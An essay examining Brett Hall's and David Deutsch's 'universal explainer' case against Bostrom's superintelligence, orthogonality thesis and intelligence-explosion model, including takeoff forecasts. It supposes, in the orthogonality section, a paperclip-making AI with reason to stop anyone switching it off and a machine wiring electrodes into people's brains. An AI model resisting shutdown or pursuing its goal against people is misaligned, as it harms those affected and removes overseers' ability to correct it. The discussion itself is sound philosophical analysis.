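# Brett Hall's case against superintelligence and Nick Bostrom's arguments

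## Who Brett Hall is and what a universal explainer is

Superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Brett Hall, an Australian science educator and podcaster, argues that nothing could be superior to us in the way the word suggests. He says a machine might think faster or remember more than a person, but it could not understand anything that people are by nature unable to understand. Hall takes this argument from the physicist David Deutsch. It bears on Bostrom's ideas of superintelligence and the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by machines that improve themselves or their successors. It also bears on his simulation argument, which is about the chance that we are living in a computer simulation.

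Hall lives in Sydney and has hosted the podcast ToKCast since 2018. It is largely about Deutsch's books *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and the podcast directory Play Podcasts listed 262 episodes by May 2026. Hall's 2025 audiobook, *The Farthest Reaches*, runs for more than four hours and applies Deutsch's idea of universality to education, IQ, immigration, AI and much else. The book's page lists his qualifications in physics, philosophy of science, astronomy and several kinds of teaching. Christofer Lövgren, who interviewed him in *The Primacy of People, with Brett Hall (1/2)*, says Hall worked as a security guard in Sydney and as a science communicator at the University of New South Wales before starting the podcast. Hall and Naval Ravikant, an entrepreneur and investor who publishes as Naval, have also interviewed Deutsch at length. In the notes to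 a 2025 series on AI forecasts, which appear in Play Podcasts' *ToKCast* listing, Hall credits Deutsch with many of the arguments and says any errors are his own.

### Knowledge as guesswork

Deutsch's theory of minds rests on a theory of knowledge, most of which comes from Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science. Popper held that people never derive theories from observations. They guess, and then they look for what is wrong with the guess, by argument and where possible by experiment. A guess that survives counts as knowledge for as long as it survives. (Nobody can know today what people will only guess tomorrow, which is why Popper and Deutsch dismiss some forecasts as prophecy.)

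When Naval (2021) asked for a summary of this in *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 2*, Hall stressed that the guesses are not random and that no method can show any piece of knowledge to be true. He used gravity as an example. Until 1919, experiments repeatedly agreed with Newton's theory, although the orbit of Mercury was a known exception. Someone who thinks such agreement justifies confidence should therefore have been most confident in the theory the day before astronomers observing an eclipse showed it was wrong. According to Hall, Newton's theory was never true but contained some truth, as does Einstein's general relativity, which replaced it and will also need correcting.

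Deutsch's main addition is a standard for choosing among guesses. A good explanation is hard to vary without losing its power to explain. *The Beginning of Infinity* compares two accounts of winter. In the Greek myth, the goddess Demeter makes the earth barren each year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth would account for winter equally well with another goddess and another grievance, so those details add nothing to the explanation. The modern account is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans away from the Sun for part of the year. Changing the tilt or the geometry would make this account predict the wrong seasons or none at all. The tilt also implies that Australia has its winter in July, which no one could have derived from the myth.

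Deutsch uses the term "universal explainer" for a being that can in principle create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. He and Hall hold that every person is one.

### The argument

The case for that claim starts from physics and ends with people.

1. A universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program that any other computer can run if it has enough time and memory, can simulate whatever the laws of physics allow. (Widely held.)
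2. The brain is a physical object, and it is itself a universal computer. (Widely held.)
3. Two universal computers differ only in speed and memory. (Established.)
4. People create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them, and this ability either reaches every explanation or stops at some fixed limit. (Philosophical conjecture.)
5. A fixed limit would make part of the world inexplicable, and to believe in such a part is to appeal to the supernatural. (Philosophical conjecture.)
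6. So any mind that can explain at all has the same reach as any other. (Philosophical conjecture.)

The result about speed and memory goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that a single machine can imitate every other machine of its kind. For example, suppose a fast machine can multiply in one step, while a slow machine can only add. A program for the fast machine multiplies 6 by 7 and then adds 1. A programmer can translate the multiplication for the slow machine by having it start at zero and add 7 six times. The slow machine then adds 1 and prints 43, as the fast machine did, but takes seven steps instead of two.

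Nothing here depends on the numbers. Every instruction of the fast machine has some translation of this sort, so the slow machine can take the instructions one at a time, work through the translation of each, record the state that the fast machine would now be in, and go on. If it runs a million times slower, a one-second calculation takes it eleven and a half days. If it fills its memory, someone has to give it more. (Turing's proof assumes a machine that never runs out, and some critics press hard on the fact that brains do.)

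Mathematics alone cannot prove that such a machine can simulate physics, because that is a claim about the physical world. Deutsch argued for the claim in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, a 1985 paper that helped to found quantum computing. It describes a machine that can simulate any finite physical system. If the claim is right, a computer could simulate a brain, since brains are made of ordinary matter. Conversely, a brain can do what other computers do, because a person with pencil, paper and enough patience can follow any program by hand. The best-known dissenter is the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks that human understanding involves something no computer can reproduce. Hall discussed that dispute in a February 2024 episode of ToKCast.

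In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch answered that all our hardware limitations come down to speed and memory, and that people can add to both, because a person could also think with any computer built to think faster than a brain. He also considered whether the brain might have special hardware, for love or mathematical insight, that makes a difference of another kind. He asked Patel to imagine somebody born without the part of the brain that does love. Deutsch argued that since this part interacts with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, a device that computed the right signals and doses could do the same job, and the person fitted with it could fall in love.

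### From computing to explaining

All of this concerns which programs a brain can run. It leaves open whether there are concepts that people cannot grasp, however much hardware they add. Deutsch told Patel that the British astronomer Martin Rees thinks there may be, because apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics and extraterrestrials might comprehend something beyond it that we never will.

Deutsch's reply depends on his view that explaining, which works by guessing and criticising, is universal in the way that some number systems are. *The Beginning of Infinity* describes several systems that a small change made universal. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers grow, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can write every whole number without extra symbols, because the same rule works for numbers of any size.

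Nobody can write down a rule for creativity, and Deutsch thinks nobody could. When Naval asked him to define creativity in *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch said that a definition would amount to a formal system, and that anything working within the system could never produce what lay outside it. People can step outside such systems. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths about numbers unprovable, and he did so by stepping out of arithmetic and explaining something about it. Darwin took the existing English words "evolution", "natural" and "selection" and gave them a meaning that solved a problem thousands of years old. Deutsch added that the set of all possible hundred-page books includes an *Origin of Species*, but Darwin did not find it by searching through them.

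This ability might still have a limit that no one has reached. Deutsch rejects that possibility by the same standard he applied to the Demeter myth, which is that good explanations are hard to vary. If some region of reality were open to superhuman minds and forever closed to ours, anything we said about it would be easy to vary, and we could put gods there as easily as aliens. *The Beginning of Infinity* remarks that anyone willing to believe in such a realm need never have given up believing in Persephone. Deutsch does allow that other beings might have more speed and memory than we have, but he thinks we can use computers for that, as earlier people used pencil and paper. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage, in which Deutsch borrows a remark from Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

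Hall made the same argument to Naval. He said that supposing we may be unable to understand the aliens, or the next laws of physics, is "nothing but the appeal to the supernatural" and logically equivalent to saying that God is out there and beyond us, though people can believe it if they like. He put the simulation hypothesis in the same class, as a claim about a reality we have no access to.

If explaining has no limit, no explainer can explain something that another cannot. Deutsch drew this conclusion when Naval asked about artificial superintelligence, which AI researchers in Silicon Valley had told Naval to expect five to ten years after human-level machines. Deutsch said there can be nothing beyond explanation. He argued that one could break any such mind's thinking into elementary computing steps and build those back up into explanations that a person could follow.

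Turing's theorem does not prove that people are universal explainers. Even sympathetic podcasters call the idea the "universal explainer hypothesis", and they devoted *Episode 87* of their show to whether anything could falsify it. Hall does not think it has to be falsifiable. In comments reproduced in a hostile blog post, *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, he wrote that good scientific explanations need to be falsifiable but that it is "a grave error to demand it in morality or philosophy". Calling the idea a "conjecture" is not a criticism, since followers of Popper regard all knowledge as conjecture.

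### Persons, animals and AGI

Hall told Deutsch, in the conversation that Naval published, that he was most excited by the answer *The Beginning of Infinity* gives to what a person is, namely a universal explainer. On this view, personhood has no halfway stage because universality has none. Hall ties personhood to creativity and disobedience, since a physicist who wants to improve on general relativity has to reject some part of it. In the earlier interview with Naval, Hall placed bacteria, cockroaches, dogs and chimpanzees on a single continuum and people outside it. As evidence he offered the view of a city from a window, which he argued no gradual increase in biological complexity could explain.

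Patel questioned this with the example of a cat that works out, with no one to copy, that it can open a door by jumping onto the handle. He suggested that this was a limited sort of creativity, but Deutsch thought it was instinct. A wolf chasing a rabbit can run between trees it has never seen before because its genes carry an extremely sophisticated program that turns what it sees into a path. Another wolf in the same spot would do the same. A wolf cannot tell a story about the chase, which Deutsch regards as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. On this account, an ape lacks the program needed to form explanations, and the size of its brain is secondary. Deutsch guessed that someone could in principle rewire an ape's brain to hold a human mind, and added that doing so would be highly immoral.

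Among people, then, differences in ability depend on efficiency and on what each person has learned and wants to learn. Deutsch gave Patel the example of Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents it, but he never will because he will never want it enough to go through the learning. The hosts of *Episode 54*, who also made the episode on falsifiability, take Hall to believe that universality implies "equal intellectual capacity". Two chapters of Hall's audiobook deal with IQ.

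The same reasoning makes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, possible. If a person is a program running on a universal computer, another universal computer could run a program of that kind. Deutsch and Hall use "AGI" to mean a person made of software. Hall once said in a video that "Only human beings have minds", but when the writer of the critical blog post objected, he replied that he had not meant to restrict universal explainers to humans. An AGI would be in the same category as people, and there is no higher category, just as no number system can represent more than all the numbers. An AGI might have better hardware, and it might improve itself, but "not reliably any more than humans can", as Deutsch told Naval.

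Neither Deutsch nor Hall thought the chatbots of the time, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, were AGIs. Deutsch used ChatGPT many times a day but thought it understood nothing, including what it had just written. Hall asked who would prompt such a system if it were put in a robot and sent out to gather data, and how it would pick out the data that mattered. Popper used to show that observers need to know what to look for by telling a lecture audience to observe, and then waiting. Hall said that if a future ChatGPT refused to chat, it might very well be an AGI, but its makers would discard it as a failed program.

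Deutsch also argued that chatbots do not understand mathematics, and said he would be wrong if they proved the Riemann conjecture, a famous problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. He did not expect that to happen. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the problem. The universality argument does not depend on whether chatbots understand mathematics. If a chatbot can explain, the argument implies that it can explain anything a person can.

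## Bostrom's Superintelligence: can one mind be qualitatively beyond another?

Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, wrote that the book "substantially raises the bar" for work on long-term AI risk. Alan Forrester, a blogger who follows Popper and Deutsch, went through it chapter by chapter in *Notes on "Superintelligence" by Nick Bostrom* (2016) and called it "a bad book". Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Hall concerns chapter 3, where Bostrom describes three forms a superintelligence could take.

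### The three forms

Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence is about performance. It does not require such an intellect to understand anything that people cannot.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, mentions that such a mind might cope by being tiny or living in a virtual world. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together. It does best at tasks that divide into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Neither form conflicts with Hall's view, since he accepts that a machine could be faster than a person or have more memory.

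Hall and Bostrom disagree about quality superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as a mind at least as fast as ours and "vastly qualitatively smarter". The definition is close to circular, and the word "qualitatively" needs explaining. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, uses the same word. Bostrom explains it by comparison.

Bostrom's main comparison is with other animals, which have no complex language, make few tools and plan very little. He argues that speed and numbers cannot explain the difference between them and us. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than we do, and ants live in large, orderly societies. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers still talk and plan as other people do. The difference must therefore have something to do with how human brains work.

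Bostrom also compares people who lack a particular talent with those who have it. Someone with congenital amusia cannot make sense of music, and someone with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces, though either may be clever in every other way. So most of us owe some of our talents to specialised brain circuits, and there may be other talents for which no human has the circuits. A mind with those talents might be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. *Superintelligence 5* proposes a research project to list some "feasible but non-realized cognitive talents" and work out what people could do with them.

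### Why Hall sees no further step

Hall has mostly answered Bostrom in speech rather than in writing. ToKCast episode 188, *Nick Bostrom on AI on "Talk TV"*, analyses a television interview with Bostrom, and ToKCast's *AI and Philosophy of Science* (2025), an extended version of a conference talk, spends six and a half minutes on Bostrom and superintelligence. Hall's view of the animal comparison is clear from his remark to Naval that everything from bacteria to chimpanzees belongs on one continuum and people do not. Forrester makes the same point directly against Bostrom: "Humans can guess and criticise explanations, animals can't."

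If that is right, the gap between apes and people is not evidence that a similar gap could exist between people and some greater mind. People differ from apes in being able to explain things, and a mind that already has this ability can improve only by explaining faster, with more memory, or from better starting ideas.

This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's analogy, because one gap in kind is poor evidence for another. But it does not rule out a second gap. To do that, Hall needs the claim that explaining has no limit, which Bostrom never granted.

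Deutsch's story about the person born without the part of the brain responsible for love is a better answer to the cases of amusia and prosopagnosia. If a missing talent comes down to a missing circuit, a device that computed the same signals could supply it, even if no human had ever had that talent. Bostrom could reply that until somebody builds the device, a mind without the talent can't catch up by thinking harder, so the gap might be temporary and still be a gap in kind.

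In the notes to the 2025 talk, Hall traces Bostrom's mistake to a theory of knowledge. He says that Bostrom, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and most others in the debate assume that an AI will create knowledge by "Bayesian reasoning". A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If it lands heads once, the probability that it is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because a two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads.

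Bayes' rule does not produce hypotheses. No amount of data about Mercury could have raised the probability of general relativity for someone who had never thought of it. Forrester goes further and says that ideas are either true or false, so nobody can assign them probabilities. Bostrom uses an ideal Bayesian agent as a model of perfect reasoning, and anyone who thinks of minds as approximations to that ideal will easily imagine one far closer to it than ours. But the comparison with animals does not depend on Bayes. A mind that was much better than people at guessing would also count as a quality superintelligence.

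### Forrester's argument from reason

Forrester's more ambitious argument is that Bostrom's idea undermines itself. Suppose a superintelligence understood something that people could never understand by rational and scientific methods. That thing would be part of the world, so it would affect, directly or indirectly, everything we think we understand. Since we could not understand those effects, we "couldn't really understand anything properly". But Bostrom relies on science and critical discussion throughout the book, including when he argues that such minds are possible. Forrester concludes that if Bostrom is right, his whole discussion is pointless.

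This argument seems to prove too much. Newton's theory explained the tides well when nobody could explain the drift in Mercury's orbit. If we can reason with theories that Hall himself counts as partly false, we could still do so if part of the world stayed beyond our understanding. Forrester might answer that Mercury's orbit was only unexplained, whereas that part of the world would be inexplicable forever. That would limit how far science could go, but it would not make our existing reasoning worthless.

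Forrester also assumes that a higher mind would understand things by some means other than reason. Bostrom could instead say that it would guess and criticise as we do, but about ideas with too many parts for a human to hold in mind at once.

### Following the steps without understanding them

Turing's result guarantees that a person could work through any mind's thinking one elementary step at a time, but not Deutsch's further claim that someone could build those steps back up into explanations a person would understand. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a man could give perfect answers to questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. Someone who worked through a superior mind's program with pencil and paper might likewise reproduce its answers without understanding them.

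Some proofs are already too long for anyone to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to find out how far one can go through the whole numbers, giving each one of two colours, before some three numbers with a² + b² = c² must all share a colour. They proved that this can be avoided up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825, and the proof took up 200 terabytes.

The best reply on Deutsch's behalf is that there was nothing in those 200 terabytes to understand. The computer eliminated an enormous number of cases without producing an explanation of why the limit is 7,825, and we don't have one either. An explanation would have some structure that made checking the cases unnecessary, and a person could learn that structure. I think this is a good reply, but it assumes that every explanation comes in pieces small enough for a person to learn, and few enough to learn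 in a lifetime.

A mathematical result from May 2026 provides a test. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, with neighbours one unit apart, give 12 such pairs, and a large grid of this kind gives nearly two pairs per point. Erdős found that finer grids with carefully chosen spacing give more, because each point can then be one unit away from others in many directions. The number of pairs per point still grows slowly in these grids as n increases, and he conjectured that in any arrangement it would grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

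An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. In *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius* (2026), a livestream of his show *Doom Debates*, Shapira read out the reaction of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who called the conjecture a major open problem that many mathematicians had tried to solve. Gowers and several other mathematicians also wrote a paper discussing the result and the mathematics.

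The disproof is hard to reconcile with the view that such systems only rearrange their data. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that restates Deutsch and Hall's case, says that language models "remix what exists in their training corpus". The corpus can hardly have contained a disproof that nobody had found. If the disproof counts as a remix of known techniques, then so do most theorems by human mathematicians.

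On the other hand, mathematicians could follow what the model had found, as Deutsch and Hall would expect. This is only one case, and a favourable one, because a proof already comes in small steps that people can check. A machine's insight into politics, for example, might be much harder to pass on.

Deutsch's known response to the mathematics of 2026 is the comment "Amazing", made when Gowers wrote about the Erdős result online. Shapira complained that Deutsch had not answered when asked whether the proof was new knowledge. Shapira also recalled debating Hall, who had argued that AI does not create new knowledge.

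Anyone who holds that position must now account for where the disproof came from. Deutsch holds that biological evolution creates knowledge without explaining anything, and he could say the same of the machines. But people learn why something is true by reading the machines' proofs, which makes that answer awkward. If the machines do explain, then on Deutsch's theory they are people, and Bostrom still has no example of a mind beyond ours.

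### Why people learn so unequally

Patel's disagreement with Deutsch starts from differences among people. If everyone can understand everything, it is odd that some people pick up advanced mathematics in their teens while others struggle with algebra for years. In his interview with Deutsch, Patel brought up identical twins who are raised in different families but have similar IQ scores, which suggests that genes contribute a good deal to these differences. The interview page links to Patel's written rebuttal, which he describes as "me contra David on AI".

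Deutsch attributes such differences to what people know and want, as with Hall and Mandarin. On the genetic evidence, *The Beginning of Infinity* argues that genes can influence a trait through culture. For example, if adults treat children differently according to their looks, twins who look alike will have some experiences in common wherever they live. A correlation alone cannot show whether genes affect a trait this way or by building a better brain.

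That is true, but it is a weak defence by Deutsch's own standard. One can always say that somebody who failed to learn something did not want it enough, or that twins resemble each other because people treated them alike. Both explanations are easy to vary. Deutsch would do better to rely on his concession that hardware can differ in speed and memory. A person who can keep fewer things in mind at once will need more time and more paper to learn the same theory.

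This preserves the principle but limits what it rules out. Suppose a gifted student masters a subject in five years and another student would need a hundred. The slower student could understand it in principle, but won't live long enough to do so. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's quality superintelligence as doing things that humans cannot do in practice, and a difference in speed or memory could be enough for that.

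It may be fairer to compare the machine with humanity than with one person. *Are Human Brains Universal*, a post in another LessWrong discussion, grants that people solve problems that chimpanzee society never will, but questions whether a much smarter AI could solve problems that human civilisation never would. If the comparison is with humanity, it does not matter that most people will never learn quantum field theory, as long as some do.

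### What Bostrom already grants

Bostrom comes close to this view himself. In Chapter 3, he distinguishes an intellect's direct reach, the tasks it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which also includes whatever it could do by first building something better suited to the job. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach. For example, a collective superintelligence would be poor at a problem that does not divide into parts. But each form could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same.

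He then adds that humans belong in the same class, provided we can eventually create some form of superintelligence. So Bostrom does not claim that any task is forever out of our reach. He thinks a superintelligence of any form could create the other forms much sooner than we could create the first one, and that is what matters for his purposes.

Hall and Bostrom therefore disagree about less than it seems. Someone who builds a machine that solves a problem has reached the solution in Bostrom's sense, even if nobody can understand the solution. Deutsch and Hall think people could always understand it. The Erdős result fits both views, because people built the machine and could then understand what it found. Telling the two views apart would require a machine that reliably got things right in some field where nobody could learn how, even after years of trying.

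### Whether a smarter mind would have better goals

Bostrom's warnings also depend on what goals a superintelligence would have. His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and even a great deal of that skill can serve a stupid goal. His example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without any hostility toward people, it can use the materials they depend on, and it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) restates the worry by saying that there is no special reason to expect a superintelligence to share our values.

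Forrester objects that Bostrom treats a goal as something one picks and then pursues "without any reconsideration". A universal explainer can criticise any idea, including its own goal, so it could ask what the paperclips are for. Forrester adds that even an AI that wanted paperclips would have to learn the best ways of making things, which include critical discussion and free markets, and so would not turn people into paperclips. Petersen, whose argument does not rely on Deutsch, also thinks that a machine that had to learn complicated goals would have to reason about them, and that this reasoning might be ethical.

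The Effective Altruism Forum essay ties this to progress in general. Ideas such as equality and liberty won out, on this view, because they were better explanations than what came before, so a mind that surpassed us in physics should surpass us in morality too. Hall's notes to *Objective Morality II*, an episode from April 2026, open with a moral rule: "Do not destroy the means of error correction." A machine that accepted it would have a reason to keep people alive, since they might notice its mistakes. (It might also decide that copies of itself could do that job.)

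Bostrom can agree that the machine would understand all this. He imagines a machine that has the goal of making us happy and puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. It may know that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make us happy, not to do what they meant. Similarly, it could know why murder is wrong without that knowledge changing its goal. If a machine judged a proposed change of goal by how many paperclips would result, it would turn the proposal down, however good the argument.

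The dispute depends on whether anyone could build a mind that was free to criticise everything except its own goal. Hall has reason to doubt it, because he connects creativity with disobedience. If he is right, nobody could make a universal explainer care only about paperclips, or make it permanently kind. Its makers would have to persuade it, as parents do their children.

Persuasion often changes people's opinions without changing their behaviour. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other academics. The ethicists were more likely to say that eating meat was wrong, but about as likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal.

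## The intelligence explosion: what speed, copies and self-improvement would change

A machine that could understand only what people can understand might still change the world very quickly if it designed its own successors. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the reason in 1965, when he introduced the term "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to work out how fast the explosion would happen.

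### Bostrom's equation

The model has two main quantities. Optimisation power, O, is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance, R, is how hard the system is to improve further at a given point. Intelligence, I, grows at the rate

dI/dt = O / R

At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, O rises as the system improves. The simplest assumption is that O rises in proportion to I, so O = cI for some constant c. How fast I then grows depends on R.

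If recalcitrance stays at a constant r, the growth rate is (c/r)I, and intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = rI, the growth rate is a constant c/r. Growth is then linear, because each improvement makes the system better at research but makes the next improvement harder to find by the same factor. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that R = r/I, the growth rate is (c/r)I², and intelligence passes every finite value within a finite time.

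Here are the three cases for a system that starts at 1, with c/r set to 1 per year:

| Years | R rises with I | R constant | R falls as I rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 | no finite value |

Nothing can become infinitely intelligent, so the assumption about R in the last column must stop being true at some point. But after six months the three systems are still fairly close together, and someone watching one of them might have trouble telling which column it was in.

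Bostrom does not claim to know R. He suggests that R might be low around the human level, because a program that had learned to read well could read whole libraries, and its owners could buy it more hardware. He considers takeoffs that last minutes or days, months or years, and decades or centuries, and he thinks the slowest kind is unlikely.

None of this requires a higher kind of mind. "Intelligence" in the equation can mean how much thinking gets done in a day. Suppose somebody builds an AGI as good as a competent engineer and runs ten copies. If the ten find a way to run twenty on the same hardware, the twenty can look for further efficiency gains. Copying a program takes minutes, while raising and educating an engineer takes more than twenty years. A copy also starts with everything the original has learned, which should matter a great deal to Deutsch, because he explains most differences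 between people by what they have learned. Universality puts no limit on R, so Hall needs some other reason to doubt the explosion.

### How much difference speed makes

Bostrom writes that a mind running a million times faster than a brain could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That is about right, since eight hours would become eight million, or about 900 years of continuous work. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a smaller figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Transistors can switch billions of times a second, and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if matching one firing took a thousand transistor operations, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and do nine years of thinking in an eight-hour day.

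Elliot Temple, a philosopher influenced by Popper and Deutsch, assumes a much larger speedup but expects it to matter much less. A commenter on Forrester's *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom* quotes Temple's reasoning. A hundred people have a hundred times the computing power of one person, so an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person is worth roughly a hundred people, and one that thinks a billion times faster is worth roughly a billion. With seven billion people alive, the billion-times-faster AI would add about a seventh to the world's thinking, which Temple says "wouldn't really change the world".

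Bostrom's and Temple's calculations are both correct, but Temple counts the total amount of thinking, while Bostrom estimates how far a single train of thought could get by the evening. The difference matters when each step depends on the one before, because a billion people can then get through a thousand steps no faster than the quickest of them can take each one.

Temple's total also depends on there being only one such machine. A thousand copies would do as much thinking as a trillion people, about 143 times as much as Temple's seven billion, though they would need a thousand times the hardware. A thousand copies of Bostrom's slower mind would add as much thinking as Temple's single machine, a seventh of what seven billion people do. Most people also don't do research. UNESCO counted just under nine million full-time researchers in 2018, so even one of Temple's machines would do more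 than a hundred times as much thinking as all of them.

Forrester objects that thinking faster isn't necessarily much use, because people thought at today's speed for thousands of years without making much progress. This is a good point about speed alone, but on Deutsch's account those people lacked a tradition of criticism. A machine that had learned modern science would have one from the start. Another commenter similarly replies to Forrester that speed would matter a lot in a mind that already had good methods. The commenter who quotes Temple answers that criticism only eliminates ideas, and that humanity already guesses and criticises on a massive scale.

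A stronger answer from Deutsch's followers is that thinking is only part of the work. If a ten-year research project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, a millionfold speed-up cuts the thinking to about five minutes, but the project still takes a year. To the machine, a one-week experiment would seem to last 19,000 years. The machine would also have to get materials, electricity and permission from people who work at the usual pace.

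A fast mind would also need critics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and has unlimited time to write scientific papers. Popper argued that this would not be science in the full sense, even if Crusoe's results happened to match ours, because nobody else could check them or correct his prejudices. A fast mind working alone would be in a similar position, and its copies might share its prejudices.

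All this would slow a machine down in medicine or particle physics, but much less in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without waiting for a physical experiment. AI research falls in between. Testing an idea usually means training a model, which takes chips and time, but a computer can do it without anybody growing cells or launching a telescope.

### Prediction and prophecy

Hall also objects to any forecast of takeoff, including *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI agents take over AI research and bring about superintelligence by the end of 2027. Hall made a series of episodes about such forecasts that year and returned to the scenario in episode 248 of ToKCast, the extended conference talk, which has a section on "Prophecy, Inevitability, Induction and Bayesianism". In the episode notes,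 he says that people who want AI to go faster and people who expect it to kill everyone share the same misconception about knowledge. He also complains that almost nobody in the field thinks the philosophy of science is relevant.

The argument against prophecy comes from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. The future depends partly on what people will discover. Knowing a discovery in advance would mean having already made it, so nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Forrester uses this argument against Bostrom and dismisses the chapter on takeoff as "vague prophecy stuff".

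Popper and Deutsch accept some kinds of prediction. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead, because a good explanation of how the Moon and the Earth move implies it and no discovery will change their orbits. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch gives an example of a forecast that depended on future inventions. In the early 1970s a colleague told him that colour television had no future, because the screens needed the rare element europium to make red, and known reserves would run out after a few hundred million sets. The colleague could not take account of screens that nobody had yet invented.

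Extrapolating a trend doesn't solve the problem, because a trend lasts only as long as its cause, and no one can rely on it without an explanation. Assigning probabilities doesn't help either, on this view, because the forecaster's list of outcomes may leave out the ideas that will matter most.

But Popper's argument proves less than Hall needs. Nobody can predict the content of a discovery without making it, but people can sometimes predict that one will come. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He could not have known how engineers would manage it, but he was roughly right. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, nearly all correct. He had expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and AI to beat people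 at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise he expected in AI-written propaganda did not come.

One good forecast could be luck, since many people make forecasts. But if nobody can foresee what machines will discover, that is also a reason to doubt forecasts of what they will not discover. Deutsch, for example, did not expect chatbots to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

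Hall argued about all this with Shapira on Doom Debates in October 2025, in an interview of more than two and a half hours that covered Bayesian probabilities and the difference between prediction and prophecy. Shapira puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at about 50%. He explained why he reasons this way in another interview, with the podcaster Donal O'Doherty, which Shapira later released on his own show. He said that wars and sports results that prediction markets give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. He also pointed out that the James Webb Space Telescope's engineers had good reasons to think it would unfold correctly on its first try, even though nobody could rehearse it in space.

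The markets are a fair reply to anyone who says that probabilities never apply to human affairs, because the wars they cover depend on what people think and decide. But we can only check a probability of 70% by collecting many cases, and humanity can end at most once. The telescope example supports Hall's argument better than Shapira's. The telescope's engineers had well-tested theories of orbits and materials, and they tested its parts on Earth, so they could make a prediction in Deutsch's sense. Nobody has a theory of superintelligent machines that is nearly as good.

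Shapira could drop the 50% figure and still give a warning. People build dams to withstand floods that may never come, knowing only that such floods are possible. Deutsch answers in *The Beginning of Infinity* that caution is also dangerous, because a civilisation that holds back new knowledge may lack it when some other disaster arrives. Knowing that a harm is possible is not enough to choose between these two risks, so anyone giving a warning must also explain how the harm would come about.

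Bostrom's equation is part of such an explanation, and it isn't prophecy. If machines do most of the work and recalcitrance (R) does not rise, growth will be exponential or faster, whatever the future inventions are. But the equation allows a takeoff of two days or two centuries, depending on R. By Deutsch's standard, it is therefore easy to vary until somebody has evidence about R.

### Diminishing returns

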